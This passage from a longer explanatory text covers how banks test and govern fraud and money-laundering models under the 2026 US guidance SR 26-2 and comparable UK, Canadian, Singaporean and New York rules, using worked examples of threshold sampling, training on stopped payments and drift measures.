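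If Jonas had opened his account in London in August 2027, his bank could have closed it without notice or explanation. The other exceptions to the notice duty cover failed identity and background checks, immigration rules, orders from the authorities, and customers whose own goods or services probably involve an offence. Jonas would know that the bank had not asked him for documents and that he had no immigration problem or business, so he could rule out most of these and guess the reason. Under the old rules, banks did not have to explain closures to anyone, so the lack of an explanation meant much less.

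Jonas would also have little chance of compensation for the report itself. In the EU, a bank that reports in good faith incurs no "liability of any kind" for it, according to Springlex's *Article 72 Disclosure to FIU* (2024). This protection covers the disclosure to the FIU, so he could still argue that the bank froze or closed his account without a real suspicion. Jayesh Shah made a similar argument about delayed payments in London.

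In the UK, Jonas could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service even if the bank had sent no notice. The ombudsman can accept the bank's evidence in confidence and decide whether the closure was fair without showing him the file. EU consumers have a right to a basic account. A bank that refuses one must normally give its reasons, unless doing so would defeat the aims of anti-money-laundering law.

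## How supervisors expect the model to be tested and governed

Customers can't challenge a suspicious activity report that nobody is allowed to tell them about, so the people who test the bank's model have to find out whether it is wrong about those customers. Supervisors call this work model risk management. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Validation is critical testing by people independent enough to challenge the model's developers.

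The EU has no single document on how to test and govern payment models. Firms have to combine the audit requirements in the technical standard on authentication, the IT rules in DORA and AMLA's draft guidelines on monitoring. American supervisors describe the whole process in one text, which they rewrote on 17 April 2026. It is useful even to banks that don't have to follow it.

### The guidance of April 2026

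The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. In 2026, the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

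The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering monitoring. In it, they had told banks that a simple tool flagging payments above a fixed amount need not count as a model, and that they did not expect banks to duplicate their compliance work. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists the agency's examiners' booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring as withdrawn.

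The programme rule still requires American banks to have their anti-money-laundering controls independently tested. No similar rule specifically covers fraud models.

### When a rule counts as a model

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and it excludes deterministic rules unless their design or use is based on such theories.

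Anna's score comes from a model, because a program used statistics to estimate its four weights from past payments. Her bank might argue that four additions aren't complex, but OCBC's system, which has 280 inputs, is clearly complex.

The bank's handwritten rule, "night transfer above 3,000 euros to a new payee", is probably not a model if an analyst picked the amount by judgement. If the analyst instead picked it by comparing fraud rates above and below several amounts, the rule rests on a statistical method and the exclusion may not apply.

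Leaving out rules is a gap, because rules can fail too. Coinbase Europe's monitoring failed in five handwritten rules that compared addresses with lists, and the American definition of a model would probably cover none of them.

The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk, from the potential for adverse consequences in 2011 to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences in 2026. If Anna misses a deadline because her bank wrongly refused a payment, the bank may lose nothing, so the harm to her may not count as model risk under the newer definition.

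### Inventory, documentation and challenge

The guidance follows a model from its design to its retirement. Applied to Anna's bank, its main parts would look like this.

| Part | What the agencies describe | At Anna's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Enough information on every model in use or development to understand its risks, alone and together | The fraud model, the money-laundering model, the phone-recognition service and the score bought from the card network |
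| Documentation | Records that keep the model running when staff change, and that track recommendations, responses and exceptions | Why the bank chose 0.80, who objected and what it did about the objection |
| Conceptual soundness | Critical analysis of the design, the assumptions and the choice of data | Whether "night" should count the same for a shift worker |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparison of the model's output with what happened | How many stopped payments were fraud |
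| Monitoring | Checks that the model still performs as customers, products and markets change | Whether fraudsters have switched to victims' own phones |
| Vendor models | The same principles, even if the vendor withholds its code and data | Whether the network's score still finds fraud |

How thoroughly a bank does each of these depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. The agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet legal requirements riskier than others, so the money-laundering model deserves close attention even if it costs little to run. A sound model can also be risky if people misuse it, for example by reading Anna's uncorrected score of 0.80 as an 80% chance of fraud.

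An inventory shows how models depend on each other. If the phone-recognition service stops responding and the bank treats every missing response as a new device, the fraud model and any login check that uses the same service will make errors at the same time. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, so the agencies also recommend assessing model risk in aggregate.

Both versions of the guidance centre on "effective challenge". Challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. If Anna's bank judges the manager who approved the threshold only by fraud losses, nobody in that department has much reason to object to stopping 1,000 honest payments a month. A challenger from another department could object, but this matters only if the bank has to respond.

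Under SR 11-7, people without a stake in the model generally validated it, and banks reviewed each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no review interval. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organised, although they still warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

### Looking inside the model

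Testers can't check a model built from hundreds of decision trees against a theory of fraud, because there is no written theory behind the model. For such models, the agencies suggest interpretability measures and comparison with other models as more practical checks.

The guidance treats interpretability as a tool for testers and gives customers no right to an explanation. A tester can average the Shapley values (each input's share of a score) over 100,000 payments and look for unexpected results, such as the strong influence of age that OCBC found. Random variation in these values between runs matters less in such an average than in a letter to one customer.

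The bank could run Anna's four-factor model alongside a tree model and examine the payments on which they disagree. If the tree model stops many payments that the simpler model would release, the testers can check whether those payments turned out to be fraud. The tree model may have found a real pattern or learned an accidental one, such as late fraud reporting by one bank branch.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need can justify using a model before it is validated, with tighter limits or closer monitoring until then. Fraud teams will often rely on this exception. For example, if a bank retrains its model overnight in response to a new scam, it could use the new version only on payments above 1,000 euros for a week and compare its refusals each day with those the old version would have made.

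A bank that retrains every week can hardly repeat a full validation each time. It could validate the retraining procedure and agree on limits in advance, so that a new version goes live without further review only if, for example, the number of stopped payments changes by less than 10%. A limit on the total would not catch a version that stops the same number of payments but from different customers, so the bank should also limit how many individual decisions change.

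### Testing a model the bank didn't build

The principles also apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor withholds the code, data and method. SR 26-2 describes validation by the bank or an outside party, an understanding of the vendor's design and development data, and ongoing performance checks.

A bank can test and monitor a vendor's model without seeing its code. It can record the model's scores for three months without acting on them, then check how well they separated fraud from honest payments. After that, it can track what share of high-scoring payments prove fraudulent. Suppose 5,000 card payments a month score 900 or more, and 150 of them prove fraudulent. If the 150 drops to 60 while the number of high scores stays the same, the vendor may have changed its model, or fraudsters may have changed their methods. The bank can tell which happened more easily if its contract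 requires the vendor to announce every new version.

The agencies are also rewriting their guidance on risks from suppliers and other third parties. They proposed new guidance on 11 September and extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list of its notices to banks.

### Sampling just below the threshold

A bank can test an alert threshold by reviewing a random sample of cases that scored just below it. Bankers call this below-the-line testing. It finds missed cases more efficiently than sampling from all unflagged accounts, because a case just below the threshold is more likely to be suspicious than one that scored near zero.

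Jonas's bank raises an alert when a risk score reaches 0.70. In a hypothetical quarter, its analysts review every alert, plus 200 accounts from each of two score bands below 0.70.

| Score | Accounts | Reviewed | Suspicious | Rate | Estimated suspicious accounts in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 400 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 800 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 32 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 1,200 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 6 |

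Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would add 800 alerts a quarter and find about 32 more suspicious accounts, or one for every 25 reviews. Going down to 0.60 would add another 1,200 alerts and find about six more accounts, or one for every 200 reviews. There is a good case for stopping at 0.65, but no supervisor has set how many suspicious accounts per alert would require a bank to lower its threshold.

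The samples are small, so these estimates are rough. With eight cases in 200, the true number in the middle band could be between about 14 and 62 (a 95% confidence interval). In the lowest band it could be as high as 33. Even if a bank reviews 60 accounts and finds none suspicious, the true rate could still be about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the sample size.

The bank should mix the sample of cases that scored below the alert threshold into the ordinary queue. If analysts knew which cases these were, they might expect to find nothing in them. The bank must also report any suspicious account it finds this way, since the duty to report doesn't depend on how the bank found it.

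The same method can justify a higher threshold. If almost no alerts scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 prove suspicious, the bank can raise the threshold to 0.75 and use its analysts' time elsewhere. It should keep the figures, because an examiner who later finds a missed case at 0.73 will want to know why the bank stopped reviewing alerts in that range.

### Stopped payments leave no outcome

Victims eventually report most of the fraud in payments that a bank lets through. When a bank refuses a payment, no money moves, so nobody reports a theft and the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. It knows about Anna because an investigator reached her by phone. Thieves are less likely to answer, so the unresolved cases probably contain more fraud than the resolved ones.

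This distorts outcomes analysis and the next model, because the bank trains that model on past payments. Anna's model stops a payment only when all four risk factors are present, since removing any one of them brings the total under the threshold. In the invented month it stops 1,070 payments, of which 70 are fraud. If the bank has no information on any of the stopped payments, it has to decide how to label them in the new training data.

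| How the bank labels the 1,070 stopped payments | Fraud rate in the training data when all four factors are present | Likely effect on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | No data | It has to extrapolate from payments with three factors or fewer |
| As legitimate, because nobody reported fraud | 0% | It may learn that the riskiest combination is safe and release it |
| As fraud, because the old model stopped them | 100% | It copies the old model's mistakes, including the one about Anna |
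| Correctly | 6.5% | It learns the real risk |

Labelling refused payments as legitimate can start a cycle. The new model releases these payments, 70 frauds a month go through, the victims report them, and the next version stops such payments again. Labelling refused payments as fraud hides the model's false positives, because every refusal counts as correct.

Leaving them out is the most defensible of the three mistakes. A logistic model can extrapolate reasonably well if the weights add up the same way when all four factors occur together. A tree model has more trouble because it learns from combinations that appear in its data, and this combination never appears.

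One remedy is to release a random sample of the payments the bank would otherwise stop. If the bank released one in twenty, it would release about 642 a year, of which about 42 would turn out to be fraud. In training, each of these payments counts twenty times, because it stands for itself and nineteen that the bank stopped. The 42 frauds then represent 840 a year, or 70 a month, which is the correct figure. The bank could also tell a supervisor that between about 5% and 9% of its refusals stop a real fraud.

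The choice has to be random, because if staff released the 642 payments that looked most harmless, the sample would make the model look worse than it is.

The bank would knowingly let people be defrauded during the test, so it should refund every loss and restrict the test to small amounts. If all 42 frauds were as large as Anna's payment, the losses would total about 200,000 euros a year, and making customers bear them would be hard to defend.

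The law may also forbid releasing suspicious payments at random as an experiment. Article 71 of the AMLR rules this out for payments a bank suspects of being criminal, because it bars the bank from executing them except in limited cases. Article 65 of the PSR would require a bank to suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, with no exception for experiments.

A bank could instead vary the threshold, drawing it at random between 0.78 and 0.82 for each payment. This gives outcomes only for payments scoring near the threshold, where the grounds for suspicion are weakest and the bank can best argue that the payment was merely unusual. Two customers with identical payments would sometimes get different answers. The bank would need to record the threshold it drew for each payment, or nobody could replay the decision later. An honest explanation to Anna would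 have to mention that chance played a part.

When a bank suspends an ordinary transfer, it has time to ask the customer about it and can learn the missing outcome that way. The record should then distinguish "customer confirmed", "customer reported fraud" and "no answer", and the developers should not count "no answer" as honest.

### Drift, and a measure that can miss it

Reports of fraud arrive slowly, since customers currently have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. To notice problems sooner, banks watch whether the distribution of scores has changed since they validated the model. The usual measure comes from credit scoring and is called the population stability index (PSI):

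PSI = Σ (oᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(oᵢ / eᵢ)

The bank divides the scores into bands. For each band *i*, eᵢ is the share of payments it expected there, oᵢ is the share it observed, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is positive whenever the two shares differ, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. By convention, a total under 0.1 means the population is stable, and a total above 0.25 calls for action. SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe the index or these limits.

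| Score band | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | −0.05 × −0.0572 = 0.00286 |
| Middle | 9% | 12% | 0.03 × 0.2877 = 0.00863 |
| High | 1% | 3% | 0.02 × 1.0986 = 0.02197 |
| Total | | | 0.03346 |

The index is about 0.033, a third of the 0.1 that would raise an alarm, even though the top band has tripled. If every payment in that band goes to an analyst, a bank with a million payments a month now has 30,000 alerts a month instead of 10,000. If the extra payments came from the lowest band, the top band would have to grow more than sixfold, to about 6.3% of payments, before the index reached 0.1.

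The usual limits suit credit scores, which lenders tend to divide into ten bands of equal size. Banks act only on fraud scores at the extreme end of the scale, and a very small band has little weight in the formula. Anna's bank stops about 0.1% of its payments. If that share tripled, the index would rise by only about 0.002.

A better alarm counts the stopped payments directly. If they occurred independently, the monthly count would typically vary by about 33 (the square root of 1,070) either side of its normal 1,070, so 1,200 would be very unusual. Fraud comes in waves, so the real variation is larger, and the bank should estimate it from its own past months.

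Measures of the score distribution can't show whether the model still catches fraud. Suppose fraudsters stop stealing logins and instead persuade customers to pay them from their own phones. The model still stops about 1,000 payments a month, but only 10 of them are fraudulent, down from 70. The index stays close to zero because the distribution of scores has barely changed. The bank finds out when victims complain, so monitoring can't replace outcomes analysis.

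The index can also raise an alarm when fraud has not increased. If thousands of customers buy new phones at Christmas, the share of payments from new devices might rise from 5% to 15%. The index for that input alone would be 0.12, enough to raise an alarm. The alarm would still be useful, because the model would stop more payments from honest customers.

### Who has to follow the guidance

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick compares this with an earlier threshold of $1 billion. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk. A bank that handles a million payments a month probably has far less than $30 billion in assets, so if Anna's bank were American, its testers might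 never need to consult the guidance.

The guidance isn't enforceable even for the largest banks. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", and the FDIC's letter to banks adds the word "alone" to that statement. In a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. KPMG interprets the statement and footnote to mean that examiners can criticise weak model management only when they can link it to such a practice or violation.

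That exception may be narrow for fraud models. On 27 August 2026 the agencies adopted a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) lists it under a headline about prioritising "material financial risks", and stopping a thousand honest payments a month poses little threat to a bank's finances. Money-laundering models are different because banks use them to comply with binding law. The same list includes a 750 million dollar assessment against Bank of America on 13 October for deficient anti-money-laundering compliance.

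### Language models and agents

SR 26-2 covers machine-learning models that score payments, but a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If OCBC were an American bank, the guidance would apply to the model that scores accounts but not to the language model that explains the scores to analysts. The agencies direct banks to use their own risk management for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves.

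In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC repeated the plan in a risk report, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The request had not appeared by early December, based on the OCC's lists of bulletins (to 2 December) and news releases (to 4 December). The agencies had already asked the industry about AI governance and controls in March 2021, according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules*.

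The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced a framework for examiners supervising banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers payments and fraud detection but is mainly meant for generative and agentic systems. The OCC still refers examiners to the April guidance for other models.

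Under the framework, the level of control depends on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By that measure, a language model that drafts notes for a fraud analyst needs fewer controls than one that can release a stopped payment.

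The framework also distinguishes between human oversight "in the loop", where an employee approves each action before it happens, and "on the loop", where an employee watches the system and can step in. A bank that let an agent decide on the 1,070 stopped payments could choose either, but only a human in the loop would clearly keep the decisions from being solely automated under the GDPR.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks. It is still a fair guide to what examiners will ask. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top American regulators have already been questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks can control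 increasingly autonomous systems.

State supervisors oversee about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Relief, or weaker discipline?

Supporters of the April guidance see it as an end to box-ticking. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach. The consultancy Patomak, in its summary *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, emphasises that the new text matches effort to risk. A tester who no longer has to review a harmless forecasting tool every year has more time for the fraud model. Banks may also replace an outdated model sooner if they expect less paperwork.

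In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation even for AI and argued that clarifying it would make AI easier to adopt (CBA, 2025). The agencies instead left the newest kinds of AI out of their guidance. A response in the American Bankers Association's magazine welcomed the planned request for information on those systems (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

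Critics worry that examiners have lost their leverage. SR 11-7 was also guidance, not law, but examiners could criticise a bank for ignoring it, and the bank's own testers could use that threat to win arguments with the business side. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request did not concern SR 26-2 itself. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

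Whether supervisors should relax testing requirements depends largely on who is harmed by a model's mistakes. If a model misprices a bond, the bank loses money, so it has good reason to test the model without pressure from examiners. When a fraud model stops an honest payment, most of the harm falls on the customer. The case for relaxing the requirements is therefore convincing for trading and forecasting models but much weaker for payment scores, which banks won't test enough out of self-interest alone.

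### Britain, Canada and Singapore

*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a review by the consultancy CRA, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. These differences matter to a payments firm that operates in several countries.

| | UK | Canada | Singapore | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Supervisory Statement SS1/23 | Guideline E-23 | Guidelines on AI risk management | Part 504 |
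| Status | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Final since 11 September 2025; applies from 1 May 2027 | Draft of 13 November 2025; comments closed on 31 January 2026 | In force since 1 January 2017 |
| Who it covers | Banks and similar firms with permission to calculate capital from their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions | All financial institutions | State-licensed banks, foreign banks' branches, cheque cashers and money transmitters |
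| Handwritten rules | Firms should consider including complex rules that matter to decisions | Probably, because the definition includes methods based on judgement | Only if part of an AI system | Yes |
| Legal force | Supervisory expectation | Supervisory guideline | Supervisory guidance | Binding regulation |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, sets out five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model. A named senior manager must be accountable for the framework. The principles cover fraud models as well as capital models, but they do not apply to banks without the PRA's permission to use internal capital models, or to payment firms supervised only by the Financial Conduct Authority. Many firms that run payment fraud models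 therefore have no equivalent UK principles to follow.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), did nearly the opposite of American supervisors. It widened its guideline from deposit-taking institutions to all federally regulated financial institutions, and expressly included AI and machine learning. Firms must rate each model's risk and match their controls to the rating, so small institutions can do less, but their size doesn't exempt them from the guideline.

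The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) draft guidelines address AI rather than models in general, and covered generative AI and agents from the start. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each one by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The draft also covers fairness, explainability, human oversight and suppliers. MAS proposed a twelve-month transition after it issues the final guidelines, so firms in Singapore should check whether that period has begun.

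### New York's annual certification

Part 504, a New York Department of Financial Services regulation, is the strictest of these texts, but it covers only money-laundering and sanctions monitoring, so it would apply to the model that flagged Jonas but not the one that stopped Anna.

The regulation describes the tests in unusual detail. A firm must base its detection scenarios, thresholds and amounts on its own risk assessment and document the assumptions behind them. Before and after it introduces a system, it must test the whole chain, including data mapping, transaction coding, scenario logic, the model and the output. It must also keep checking whether its thresholds remain relevant, which makes below-the-line sampling hard to avoid in practice. The duty applies to the monitoring programme, so a firm can't avoid it by arguing that its rules are not a model. Testing each scenario's logic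 on all kinds of transactions might have found the faults at Coinbase Europe.

By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complied in the previous year. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years and document any area that needs material improvement and its plans to fix it. The department's 2015 proposal would have exposed a compliance officer who signed a false certificate to criminal penalties. Banks objected that this would drive good people out of the job, and the department removed the provision from the final version.

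Board members can ask who tested the model and what the testers found, and having to sign gives them a personal reason to ask before April. Their signatures may still add little if they don't understand the model, and most couldn't judge one. The certificate also gives the department something specific to enforce. In August 2022 it fined the cryptocurrency arm of the broker Robinhood 30 million dollars, partly because the company had relied for too long on manual monitoring that could not handle its volume of transactions. The department found that, given such weaknesses, the company should not have certified its compliance for 2019.
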